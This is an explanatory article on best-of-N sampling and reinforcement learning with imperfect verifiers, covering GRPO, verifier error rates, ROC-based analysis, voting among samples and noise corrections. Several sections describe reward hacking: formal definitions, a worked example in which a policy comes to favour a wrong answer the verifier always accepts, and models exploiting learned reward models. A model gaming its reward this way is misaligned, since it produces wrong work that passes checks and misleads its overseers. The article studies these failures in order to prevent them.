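# Reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling without a perfect verifier, and learned rewards in science

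## What are reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling, and why do they need a verifier?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both use this variation. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N answers from the model, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning (RL) also scores a batch of answers, but then adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Both methods use only the score to distinguish good answers from bad ones, so their results depend heavily on where the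 score comes from.

One example is a problem from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math questions that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people. Three of them drink three cans each, two drink four each and one drinks five. How many cans are left? They drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of the 36 cans, which leaves 14.

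Researchers call the model in this setting a policy. For the soda question, the policy is a probability distribution over every text the model might write in reply, including texts that end in 14, in 13 or in no number. A verifier is any procedure for deciding whether an answer is correct. Here, a few lines of code can find the last number in the reply and compare it with 14. The reward is a number assigned to an answer, usually 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if not. The letter p stands for the chance that a single answer drawn from the policy is right.

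### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to a question from the same fixed policy, scores each one, and returns the answer with the top score. Cobbe and colleagues did this with N = 100 and used a second language model, the verifier, to score the answers. They first trained a generator on GSM8K, had it write 100 solutions to every training problem, and marked each solution right or wrong by its final number. They then trained the verifier to predict those marks. With enough training data, choosing answers with the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times bigger.

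Simple probability explains why drawing many answers is attractive. One answer is wrong with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all N are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a policy answers the soda question correctly one time in twenty (p = 0.05), ten draws will include at least one correct answer about 40% of the time, and a hundred draws will 99.4% of the time.

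But a hundred draws from this policy also contain about 95 wrong answers, and a program that picked one at random would still be right only 5% of the time. Producing a right answer and recognising it are separate problems, and *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured them separately. Its measure of the first, "coverage", is the share of problems for which at least one sample is right. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered competition-style problems from a set called MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. The researchers then tried to pick out the right answers without knowing them, either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model, which is trained on data to score answers. Over the same range, the success rate of the method that improved most rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. The extra 9,900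 samples barely helped because neither method could reliably pick out the right answers.

### One training step of GRPO

Best-of-N has to generate N samples and run the verifier for every question. Reinforcement learning does the sampling and verifying during training, so the trained policy can then answer with one sample and no verifier. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Here is one GRPO step on the soda question.

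1. The policy writes a group of answers. Say there are eight, and two of them end in 14.
2. The verifier scores them: 1 for each of the two right answers, 0 for each of the other six.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, here 0.25, and divides by the group's standard deviation, here 0.43. The result is each answer's advantage: +1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one.
4. The algorithm changes the model's parameters to raise the probability of every token in the answers with a positive advantage, and to lower it for every token in the others.

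Subtracting the group's mean scores each answer relative to the others. If seven of the eight answers had been right, each would have received only +0.38, and the wrong one −2.65. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and uses that prediction as the point of comparison. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

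Two methods limit how far training moves the policy. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set range around its old value. A penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained distribution of answers has moved from the original policy, discourages gradual drift.

The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward, because every advantage is zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. The formula for best-of-N therefore matters in training too, because it gives the chance that a group contains a right answer. At p = 0.05, that chance is 56% for a group of 16 and 96% for a group of 64. DeepSeek used groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and groups of 16 for the model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A first version of that later model, trained by reinforcement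 learning alone, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its rewards came from simple rules that checked the final answer and the layout of the reply.

GRPO gives every token in an accepted answer the same advantage. If a reply contains a mistake but still ends in 14, GRPO reinforces the mistake along with everything else. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

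### What a perfect outcome verifier provides

A perfect outcome verifier accepts a final result exactly when it does what the task's author intended. With such a verifier, a policy's average reward equals its true success rate, so any training step that raises the average reward also raises the success rate.

With a perfect verifier, drawing more samples also never hurts. An extra sample may add a right answer, and it cannot displace one already found, because every wrong answer scores lower. Best-of-N then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the probability that a single sample is right, and this never falls as N grows. Brown and colleagues therefore interpret coverage as the score that a perfect verifier would reach. None of this holds if the verifier makes mistakes, and more samples can then eventually make the returned answer worse.

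The other benefit is that nobody has to mark the model's answers. Someone writes the answer key or the tests once, and a computer then checks millions of answers. Writing them can still take a lot of work. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating verifiers, notes that most tasks collected from real-world use come without a verifier and cannot be used for training until someone writes one, which is slow and expensive.

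Even a perfect outcome verifier checks only the result, so it passes a solution in which two errors cancel out. It also cannot help a policy that never produces a right answer. Brown and colleagues took up to 10,000 samples per problem from eight Pythia models on a set of competitive programming problems, and none of the models solved any of the problems.

### Why mathematics and code came first

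Mathematics and programming offered the closest thing to such a verifier at low cost. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe for open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its starting point was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's comparisons between answers train a reward model, and that model then scores the policy. *Tulu 3* kept the objective and replaced the reward model with a function v that checks the answer. Training maximises the average of

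v(x, y) − β · KL,

where x is the question, y the answer, KL the divergence from the original policy, and β a number that sets how much that divergence costs.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the model had to put its final answer to a math problem in a fixed place, such as a box, where a program could compare it with the answer key. For competition programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against prepared test cases. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because its researchers had observed that a model can learn to exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have required more computing power and complicated the process.

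Rules are a convenient way to check answers only when the answers are short. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that reference answers average one word in GSM8K's test set and 1.3 words in MATH's. Among the real exam questions they analysed, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems had a single numerical answer that rules could check, and the share fell to 45.4% for questions from many subjects.

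The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, turned this experience into a general claim. Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to fill in and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and a new diet takes a minute to propose and years to test. People can shift the balance by preparing an answer key or a thorough set of test cases in advance. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions:

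- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at once;
- the check tracks the quality of the solution closely;
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

Wei argues persuasively that fast, accurate checks allow many training steps with a lot of information in each. But his evidence is weaker than the word "law" suggests. He observes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them, but he also says that a benchmark failing the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Researchers had therefore already filtered the solved benchmarks for ease of checking, so AI's success on them cannot show how it would have done on the rest.

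The idea that checking is easier than solving has firmer support when it is limited to some tasks. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) used language models as verifiers and found that their accuracy at checking was high relative to their accuracy at solving on AIME, GSM8K, Sudoku and a logic puzzle called 3SAT. On the other tasks in the study, checking an answer took essentially the same knowledge as finding it.

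A deterministic verifier cannot be perfect unless Wei's condition about agreement holds. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes a proof that no such verifier can be perfectly accurate when the question alone does not settle which answers are acceptable. A verifier can accept many good answers to one question, but if two people ask the same question and would accept different answers, its verdict on some answers will be wrong for one of them.

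### When the reward and the goal come apart

Real verifiers make two kinds of error: they accept some wrong answers (false positives) and reject some right ones (false negatives). The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it rejects.

The soda question is an example of both. The worked solution in Cobbe and colleagues' paper mistakenly adds an extra 3 to the number of cans drunk, which makes the total 25 and the final answer 11. A program that used this answer key would reject the correct answer, 14, and reward 11. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain a serious error, but these errors can still affect results. Brown and colleagues found that a larger Llama model failed to reach full coverage on a sample of GSM8K because one answer in the key was wrong.

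The proxy reward is the score that a method optimises, and the true reward is the quality that the score is meant to measure. With the faulty key, the proxy reward is higher for 11, while the true reward is higher for 14. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward without doing what the task's author intended. Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy reward past the point where the true reward begins to fall.

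*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom leaves out the kitchen but is not hackable, since it never ranks a worse result above a better one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

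Harmless proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if policies may choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is safe in this sense only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The definition is strict because a single bad swap between policies makes a proxy unsafe, even if training would never find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking more practically, as optimisation that produces a policy with a lower true reward than the one it started from.

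### From proof checkers to human preference

Developers use many kinds of scorer, and each checks something narrower than "the answer is good".

| Scorer | What it checks | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, such as Lean | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem |
| Test suite | The program gives the expected output on chosen inputs | What the program does on all other inputs |
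| Answer key with matching rules | The final answer matches the stored one | Whether the key is right and the reasoning sound |
| Judge model with a reference answer | Another model finds the answer equivalent to the reference | Whether that model is right |
| Judge model with a rubric | Another model finds the listed criteria met | Everything the list omits, and the judge's own errors |
| Reward model trained on preferences | The answer resembles answers that won earlier comparisons | Whether it is correct, or merely has the look of a winner |
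| Human comparison | A person likes this answer better than another | Whether the preferred answer is correct |

The programs in the upper rows have practical advantages. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, a program gives the same answer the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and can't be swayed by flattery as a learned scorer can. But programs also make mistakes. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the limits of public unit tests, the small checks that come with a coding problem. Failing one is good evidence that the submitted code is wrong, but passing them all shows only that these tests found no fault. Matching rules tend to reject right answers instead. In the mathematics studies that Gupta and Joshi collected, at least 99% of the answers that such rules accept are right, but the rules recognise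 only 86% to 93% of the right answers on average. For example, a rule that compares text may reject 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2.

A judge model can handle longer answers. Su and colleagues gave a judge the question, an expert's reference answer and the last line of the policy's reply. They used the probability the judge assigned to its verdict as a reward between 0 and 1. Two large models from different developers agreed almost perfectly on which replies matched the reference. This is encouraging, although two judges can make the same mistake.

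When a question has no single reference answer, a judge model can score the answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria for that question. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual way to calculate the score. Each criterion has a weight, negative for faults, and the score is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. If a rubric gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for advice on follow-up, and −4 for a dangerous recommendation, a reply with the right diagnosis, no advice on follow-up, and the dangerous recommendation scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which averages the verdicts on a checklist, notes that such partial credit lets the policy learn from replies that are only partly right, but also rewards it for leaving work unfinished.

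Preferences are the loosest standard, and they may come from a model instead of people. To train its reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models compare pairs of answers, four times per pair and in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It then used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In some fields, developers don't have comparisons. They have only demonstrations, which are examples of good answers without scores, and must infer the reward from them.

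## What does a verifier that makes mistakes do to best-of-N sampling?

A verifier that only accepts or rejects gives every accepted answer the same score, so best-of-N sampling must choose among them at random. The chosen answer is as likely to be right as the first accepted answer would be if the program drew answers one at a time. This probability depends on p, on the false-positive rate (FPR) and on the true-positive rate (TPR), which is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts.

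A fresh answer is both right and accepted with probability p·TPR, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)·FPR. The accuracy of the first accepted answer is therefore

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

Suppose a verifier has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05. Of 2,000 answers from a policy with p = 0.30, 600 are right and 1,400 are wrong. The verifier accepts 570 of the right answers and 70 of the wrong ones, so 89% of the accepted answers are right. For a policy that solves the soda question with p = 0.05, 100 of the 2,000 answers are right and 1,900 are wrong. The verifier accepts 95 of each, so 50% of the accepted answers are right.

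This formula doesn't include N, so more draws make the verifier likelier to accept something but don't make an accepted answer likelier to be right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the success rate after N draws as the accuracy of an accepted answer multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that the verifier accepts a single answer. On the soda question, s is 0.095, so best-of-N succeeds 32% of the time with ten draws and 50% with a hundred. With a perfect verifier, the figures were 40% and 99.4%.

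When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by TPR/FPR, which is 19 here, so odds of 1 to 19 become even. A verifier that accepted every right answer would raise accuracy on the soda question only from 50% to 51%, while cutting the FPR from 5% to 1% would raise it to 83%. If the FPR is zero, false negatives only increase the number of draws needed.

Extra draws aren't always available, though. Iyengar analysed an AI agent's attempts to fix real software issues from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. A language model scored each fix. When the agent had one attempt per issue, discarding every fix that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of the discarded fixes were correct and there were no other attempts to use instead.

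### Weak models and incomplete tests

The formula implies a ceiling on what a weak model can achieve by trying many times. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured that ceiling on programming problems in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024; published at ICLR 2026). HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems with unit tests, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests to the same problems. The researchers used the original tests as the verifier and counted a program as right only if it also passed the added ones. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from models ranging from small open ones, such as CodeGen and Code Llama, to GPT-4o. They excluded 14 problems on which a program failed the original tests but passed the extended ones, so the verifier's only errors were false positives.

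For each model, they compared the accuracy of a single program with the accuracy of programs that had passed the original tests, which is the best the model can do with unlimited samples. This limit was lower for weaker models. For several of them it was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single sample, so no amount of sampling would let them match it. The pattern was similar on a second benchmark, MBPP.

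Much of the effect came from problems that had poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems analysed, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also converted them to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which falls as models get stronger. The FPR in the formula above is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and it rises as models get stronger. Iyengar measured this second rate for 17 models on HumanEval+ and found that it rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured a different quantity.

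Both trends can hold at once. Suppose the strong model solves 90% of problems and the weak one 10%, and that the tests accept every correct program. At Iyengar's FPRs, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, against 12% of the weak model's. Each wrong program from the strong model is more likely to pass the tests, but the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. Because the verifier's FPR depends on the model, a developer who switches models has to measure it again.

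### When to stop drawing

The calculations so far treat a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, so extra draws through an accept-or-reject verifier never lower the success rate. But a program with a hidden bug can do more damage than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave a right program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and an accepted wrong program a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even when computing time was treated as free.

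The limit is low because problems differ in difficulty. Easy problems get an accepted answer within a few attempts, so a problem that still has none after several attempts is probably hard, and an answer accepted on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of problem. In their figures for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy and Llama solves them 87% of the time, while 42% are hard and it solves them 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones.

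The chance that a problem is hard is 42% before the first attempt, 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. On a hard problem, the verifier accepts a correct program on 13% of attempts and a wrong one on 22%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the third attempt does more harm than good on average, so the best policy is to give up after two. If the harm is ten times the benefit, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average, so the best number of samples is zero. Stroebl and colleagues got zero at that ratio for almost every model they analyzed.

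The best point to stop sampling varies between models. For the Code Llama family and Cohere's Command models, the share of wrong programs among the accepted ones grew slowly with the number of samples, so it makes sense to draw many more samples from them when errors do little harm. The researchers couldn't explain why models differed in this way. They also had no evidence on how much harm an error does in any real deployment, and the best number of samples depends heavily on that.

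Verifier errors show a similar rise with the number of attempts on mathematics problems. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts recheck solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of them on problems that had needed two attempts, 35% on problems that had needed three or four, and 49% on problems that had needed five to eight. Two language models given the same job rejected far fewer solutions, with rates of 24.4% and 12.6% on problems that had needed five to eight attempts.

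### Verifiers that give scores

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. A strict threshold accepts few wrong answers but also few right ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold changes. It runs from the bottom left, where the verifier accepts almost nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything.

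*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, on a single question, this curve and p determine the accuracy of two ways of using a verifier. One is rejection sampling, which draws answers until one scores above the threshold. The acceptance formula gives its accuracy, with the TPR and FPR read off the curve. Rejection sampling takes 1/(p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR) draws on average, or about 10.5 with the verifier from the soda example.

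The other is best-of-N, which fails when a wrong answer outscores the other N − 1. Take a wrong answer whose score is matched or beaten by a share F of all wrong answers. One other draw scores lower with probability

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − TPR(F)),

and all N − 1 others do so with probability ψ(F)^(N−1). Averaging over the possible wrong answers gives

accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF.

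For N = 2, this reduces to p² + 2p(1 − p)·A, where A is the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one).

Rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws, provided the ROC curve is concave, meaning that a stricter threshold never makes the accepted answers less accurate. The advantage comes from stopping as soon as the verifier accepts an answer, and it is clearest when the verifier is perfect. On the soda question, rejection sampling with a perfect verifier needs twenty draws on average and always returns a right answer. Best-of-20 also uses twenty draws but succeeds only 64% of the time, because it keeps drawing after finding a right answer and stops at twenty even if it hasn't found one.

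Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models as both policies and verifiers. On single questions, the measured accuracies closely matched the formulas' predictions. Across the full test sets of GSM8K and MATH500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, rejection sampling did better at small budgets and best-of-N caught up at larger ones. Best-of-N still has practical advantages, because the amount of computation is known beforehand and all N answers can be drawn in parallel. Rejection sampling can run for a very long time on a question where nothing passes, so the researchers capped it at 25 draws on the full test sets.

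With unlimited compute, both methods reach the same accuracy. That accuracy is 100% if some right answers score higher than every wrong answer. Otherwise, the acceptance formula gives the accuracy, with TPR/FPR replaced by the slope of the ROC curve at its bottom-left corner. Only the highest scores affect the accuracy limit, so a verifier that is good on average can still keep accuracy low if it gives a few wrong answers the highest scores.

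Results at small sampling budgets also can't predict results at large ones. The improvement from the first few draws of rejection sampling depends on the top-right end of the curve, while the highest accuracy the method can reach depends on the bottom-left end. On GSM8K, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at small budgets and differed only at larger ones.

If the curve is concave and answers are simply right or wrong, best-of-N never gets worse as N grows. It can get worse if the curve is not concave, and it can fail in other ways when the scores stand in for a graded quality. The ceiling may also apply to reinforcement learning, because Dorner and colleagues prove that when the reward is a pass or fail at a fixed threshold, the best policy approaches the output of rejection sampling as the KL penalty shrinks to zero.

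### Voting among the best

The acceptance formula assumes that the program returns one accepted answer without comparing it with the others. When answers are short, a vote among the accepted answers can help. Half of the accepted answers to the soda question are the correct answer, 14. If the wrong half is spread over 11, 13, 15 and other numbers, 14 is the most common, so a vote picks it, but if every wrong answer is 11, the vote is a tie.

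Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, apply this idea to reward models. They observed that the result of best-of-N often depends on chance. On about 175 of 500 mathematics questions, best-of-64 returned the right answer between 10% and 90% of the time. Running it repeatedly and taking the most common result would be more reliable, but would take much more computation.

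Their method reuses a single batch of N answers. It draws thousands of small random subsets from the batch, with replacement, finds the top-scoring answer in each subset, and returns the final answer that wins most often. The subsets have to be much smaller than the batch. A subset of size N would contain the batch's top-scoring answer about 63% of the time, so that answer would win most of the subsets and the method would return the same result as ordinary best-of-N. A subset size of √N, about 11 for a batch of 128, works well.

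The researchers tested their method on five benchmarks with three language models and two reward models, and it beat best-of-N in 25 of the 30 combinations. The table gives the accuracy in percent for the language model Qwen2.5-3B and the reward model GRM with N = 128.

| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Most common answer, no reward model | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 63.95 | 66.40 | 69.95 |
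| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 66.10 | 65.60 | 69.30 |
| MMLU-Pro, chemistry | 49.00 | 52.50 | 56.45 |
| GSM8K | 80.95 | 80.40 | 82.85 |
| CommonSenseQA | 77.70 | 76.20 | 77.40 |

The largest gain on MATH500 was 11.35 points, from 51.55% to 62.90%, with Llama-3.1-8B and the reward model ArmoRM. Plain voting without any reward model already reached 60.65% in that setup, so most of the gain came from voting. The method also lowers accuracy on some questions. When the most likely result of best-of-N is wrong, voting returns it almost every time, whereas best-of-N would occasionally return a correct answer. The method needs final answers that a program can count, which rules out essays and most code.

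### When the ceiling does not bind

A proof checker that never accepts an invalid proof does not cap the rate at which best-of-N sampling finds valid ones. A verifier with a very low false positive rate (FPR) can be nearly as good when the number of draws, N, is modest. Iyengar proves that false positives lower the success rate by at most N times the FPR. With an FPR of one in 10,000 and a hundred draws, they lower it by at most one percentage point.

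A developer can add a second verifier. If its errors are independent of the first one's, both among right answers and among wrong answers, then requiring both to accept multiplies the odds twice. On the soda question, two verifiers with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 turn odds of 1 to 19 into 19 to 1, for an accuracy of 95%. This takes about 21 draws on average instead of 10.5. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version, in which the number of verifiers needed grows only logarithmically as the target error rate shrinks.

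Independent verdicts are hard to get, and asking the same verifier again doesn't provide them. According to *FUSE* (2026), averaging repeated verdicts removes their randomness but leaves the verifier's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) unchanged. Different verifiers can also make the same mistakes. Iyengar examined eight judge models' verdicts on Llama-3.1-70B's answers to MATH-500 and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges.

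A majority vote among such judges lowers the ceiling whenever it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. On MATH-500, replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the success rate barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 points to the success rate with 64 samples.

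Weighting the verifiers by their accuracy works better than counting them equally. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, which discards the worst verifiers and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. It uses correct labels for only about 1% of the questions. The estimate assumes that the verifiers make errors independently, but Weaver still raised Llama 3.3 70B's average on reasoning and mathematics tasks to 87.7%, about the level of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

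In Iyengar's analysis of the scores released with Weaver, the results were less consistent. Choosing the answer with the highest combined score gave 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for choosing by the judges' verdicts. On GPQA it gave about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from asking a single judge once. He recommends testing selection methods on a small set of labelled questions before choosing one.

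## What does a verifier that makes mistakes do to reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning repeatedly uses a verifier's verdicts to change the policy, whereas best-of-N sampling uses them only once. The verifier's errors can therefore average out or build up during training, depending mostly on whether they follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

The simplest errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer with probability TPR and every wrong answer with probability FPR, and makes a fresh random decision each time. A policy with success rate p then earns an average reward of

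p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·p.

The average reward is a straight line in the success rate p, with a slope equal to the TPR minus the FPR. If the TPR is higher than the FPR, any change that raises the average reward also raises the success rate, and the reward is highest when every answer is right. A perfect verifier has a slope of 1, and one with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 has a slope of 0.7. Training with the second verifier needs more samples to tell a real improvement from luck, but it still moves the policy toward a higher success rate. If the two rates are equal, the reward contains no information about correctness, and if the FPR is higher, training makes the policy worse.

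Reinforcement learning depends on the difference between the verifier's TPR and FPR, while best-of-N depends on their ratio. On the soda question, a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 limited best-of-N to 50% accuracy. Reinforcement learning can exceed 50% with the same error rates if the errors are random, because a wrong answer that the verifier accepts once will probably be rejected the next time. The limit returns if the verifier always gives the same answer the same verdict, because some wrong answers then earn the full reward every time and training doesn't discourage them. Dorner and colleagues' proof that the best policy approaches the output of rejection sampling applies to this case.

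### Errors that a policy can find

Fixed errors do the most damage when one kind of wrong answer passes more reliably than an honest attempt. For example, a policy might have an honest strategy, which solves the problem and passes half the time, and an exploit, which produces a wrong answer that the verifier always accepts. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, each training step multiplies each strategy's share of the samples by the exponential of its mean reward, then rescales the shares to add up to one. The ratio of exploit samples to honest ones then grows by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65, per step. In the table, the exploit starts at 1% of samples.

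| Step | Exploit's share | Average reward | True success rate | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.51 | 49.5% | 2% |
| 5 | 11% | 0.55 | 44.5% | 20% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.80 | 20.0% | 75% |
| 15 | 95% | 0.97 | 2.6% | 97% |

A developer who tested this verifier before training would measure a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 2%, and would expect training to work almost perfectly. But the FPR rises during training, even though the verifier never changes, because the policy increasingly writes the one wrong answer that passes.

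Making the exploit rarer delays its takeover but doesn't prevent it. An exploit that starts at one sample in a million makes up most of the samples after 28 steps instead of ten. In practice, rarity helps more than this calculation suggests, because a policy can only learn from answers it samples. A run that draws 1,000 answers per step would sample a one-in-a-million exploit about once in 1,000 steps on average, so a short run may never sample it. The exploit's advantage is largest on problems that the policy cannot solve, and it has no advantage on problems that the policy always solves honestly.

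### Correcting for random errors

If the verifier's errors are random and a developer knows how often they occur, simple arithmetic can undo their effect on the average reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two such corrections for the noise model described above.

Their backward correction replaces the observed reward R with

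(R − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The average reward is exactly 1 for a right answer, which the verifier accepts 80% of the time, and 0 for a wrong one. The method needs both error rates, and it becomes unstable when they are high, because dividing by a small denominator (TPR − FPR) magnifies random variation.

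The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR), which is 1 − TPR. It gives an accepted answer a weight of FNR and a rejected one a weight of FNR − 1, or 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The weight then averages zero for a right answer and −0.7 for a wrong one. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, and right answers become more likely because the probabilities must add up to one.

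Neither correction has any effect in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation cancels any correction that only shifts and rescales the rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore left out the division, and in the forward version they also left out the subtraction.

They estimated the FNR during training by rechecking a sample of rejected answers. A rule-based checker marks every answer, and a random tenth of those it rejects go to TinyV, a small language model trained to recognise right answers that rules miss. Suppose the rules accept 400 answers and reject 600, and TinyV judges six of the 60 it rechecks to be right. That suggests 60 false negatives among the 600, so the estimated FNR is 60/(400 + 60), or 13%. A running average smooths the estimate from step to step. The procedure assumes that the rules accept almost no wrong answers and that TinyV's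 verdicts are right.

The researchers trained four small models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, with one answer per problem.

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rules | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
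| Model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Rules and appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Rules, appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over training with rules alone, although the error ranges overlap for Llama and the larger Qwen model. Much of the gain disappeared when each model got eight attempts per problem, with rules alone doing slightly better for Llama and about equally well for the smaller Qwen model. Appeals without the correction did worse than rules alone for three of the four models, which could happen if TinyV also overturned some correct rejections. Using a model as the only judge was worse still, and left Llama below its starting point.

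It isn't clear that knowing the error rate produced the gains. Under the noise model, uncorrected rewards already move the policy in the right direction on average, and the forward correction differs from them only by a constant, which doesn't affect the average update. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the constant matters in practice because of clipping and small batches. Their version also lets the policy learn from a group in which every answer was rejected, from which GRPO learns nothing. The changed update may therefore matter as much as the estimate of the FNR. In a test with artificial noise and a true FNR of 0.2, the forward correction worked about equally well with wrong values between 0.1 and 0.3.

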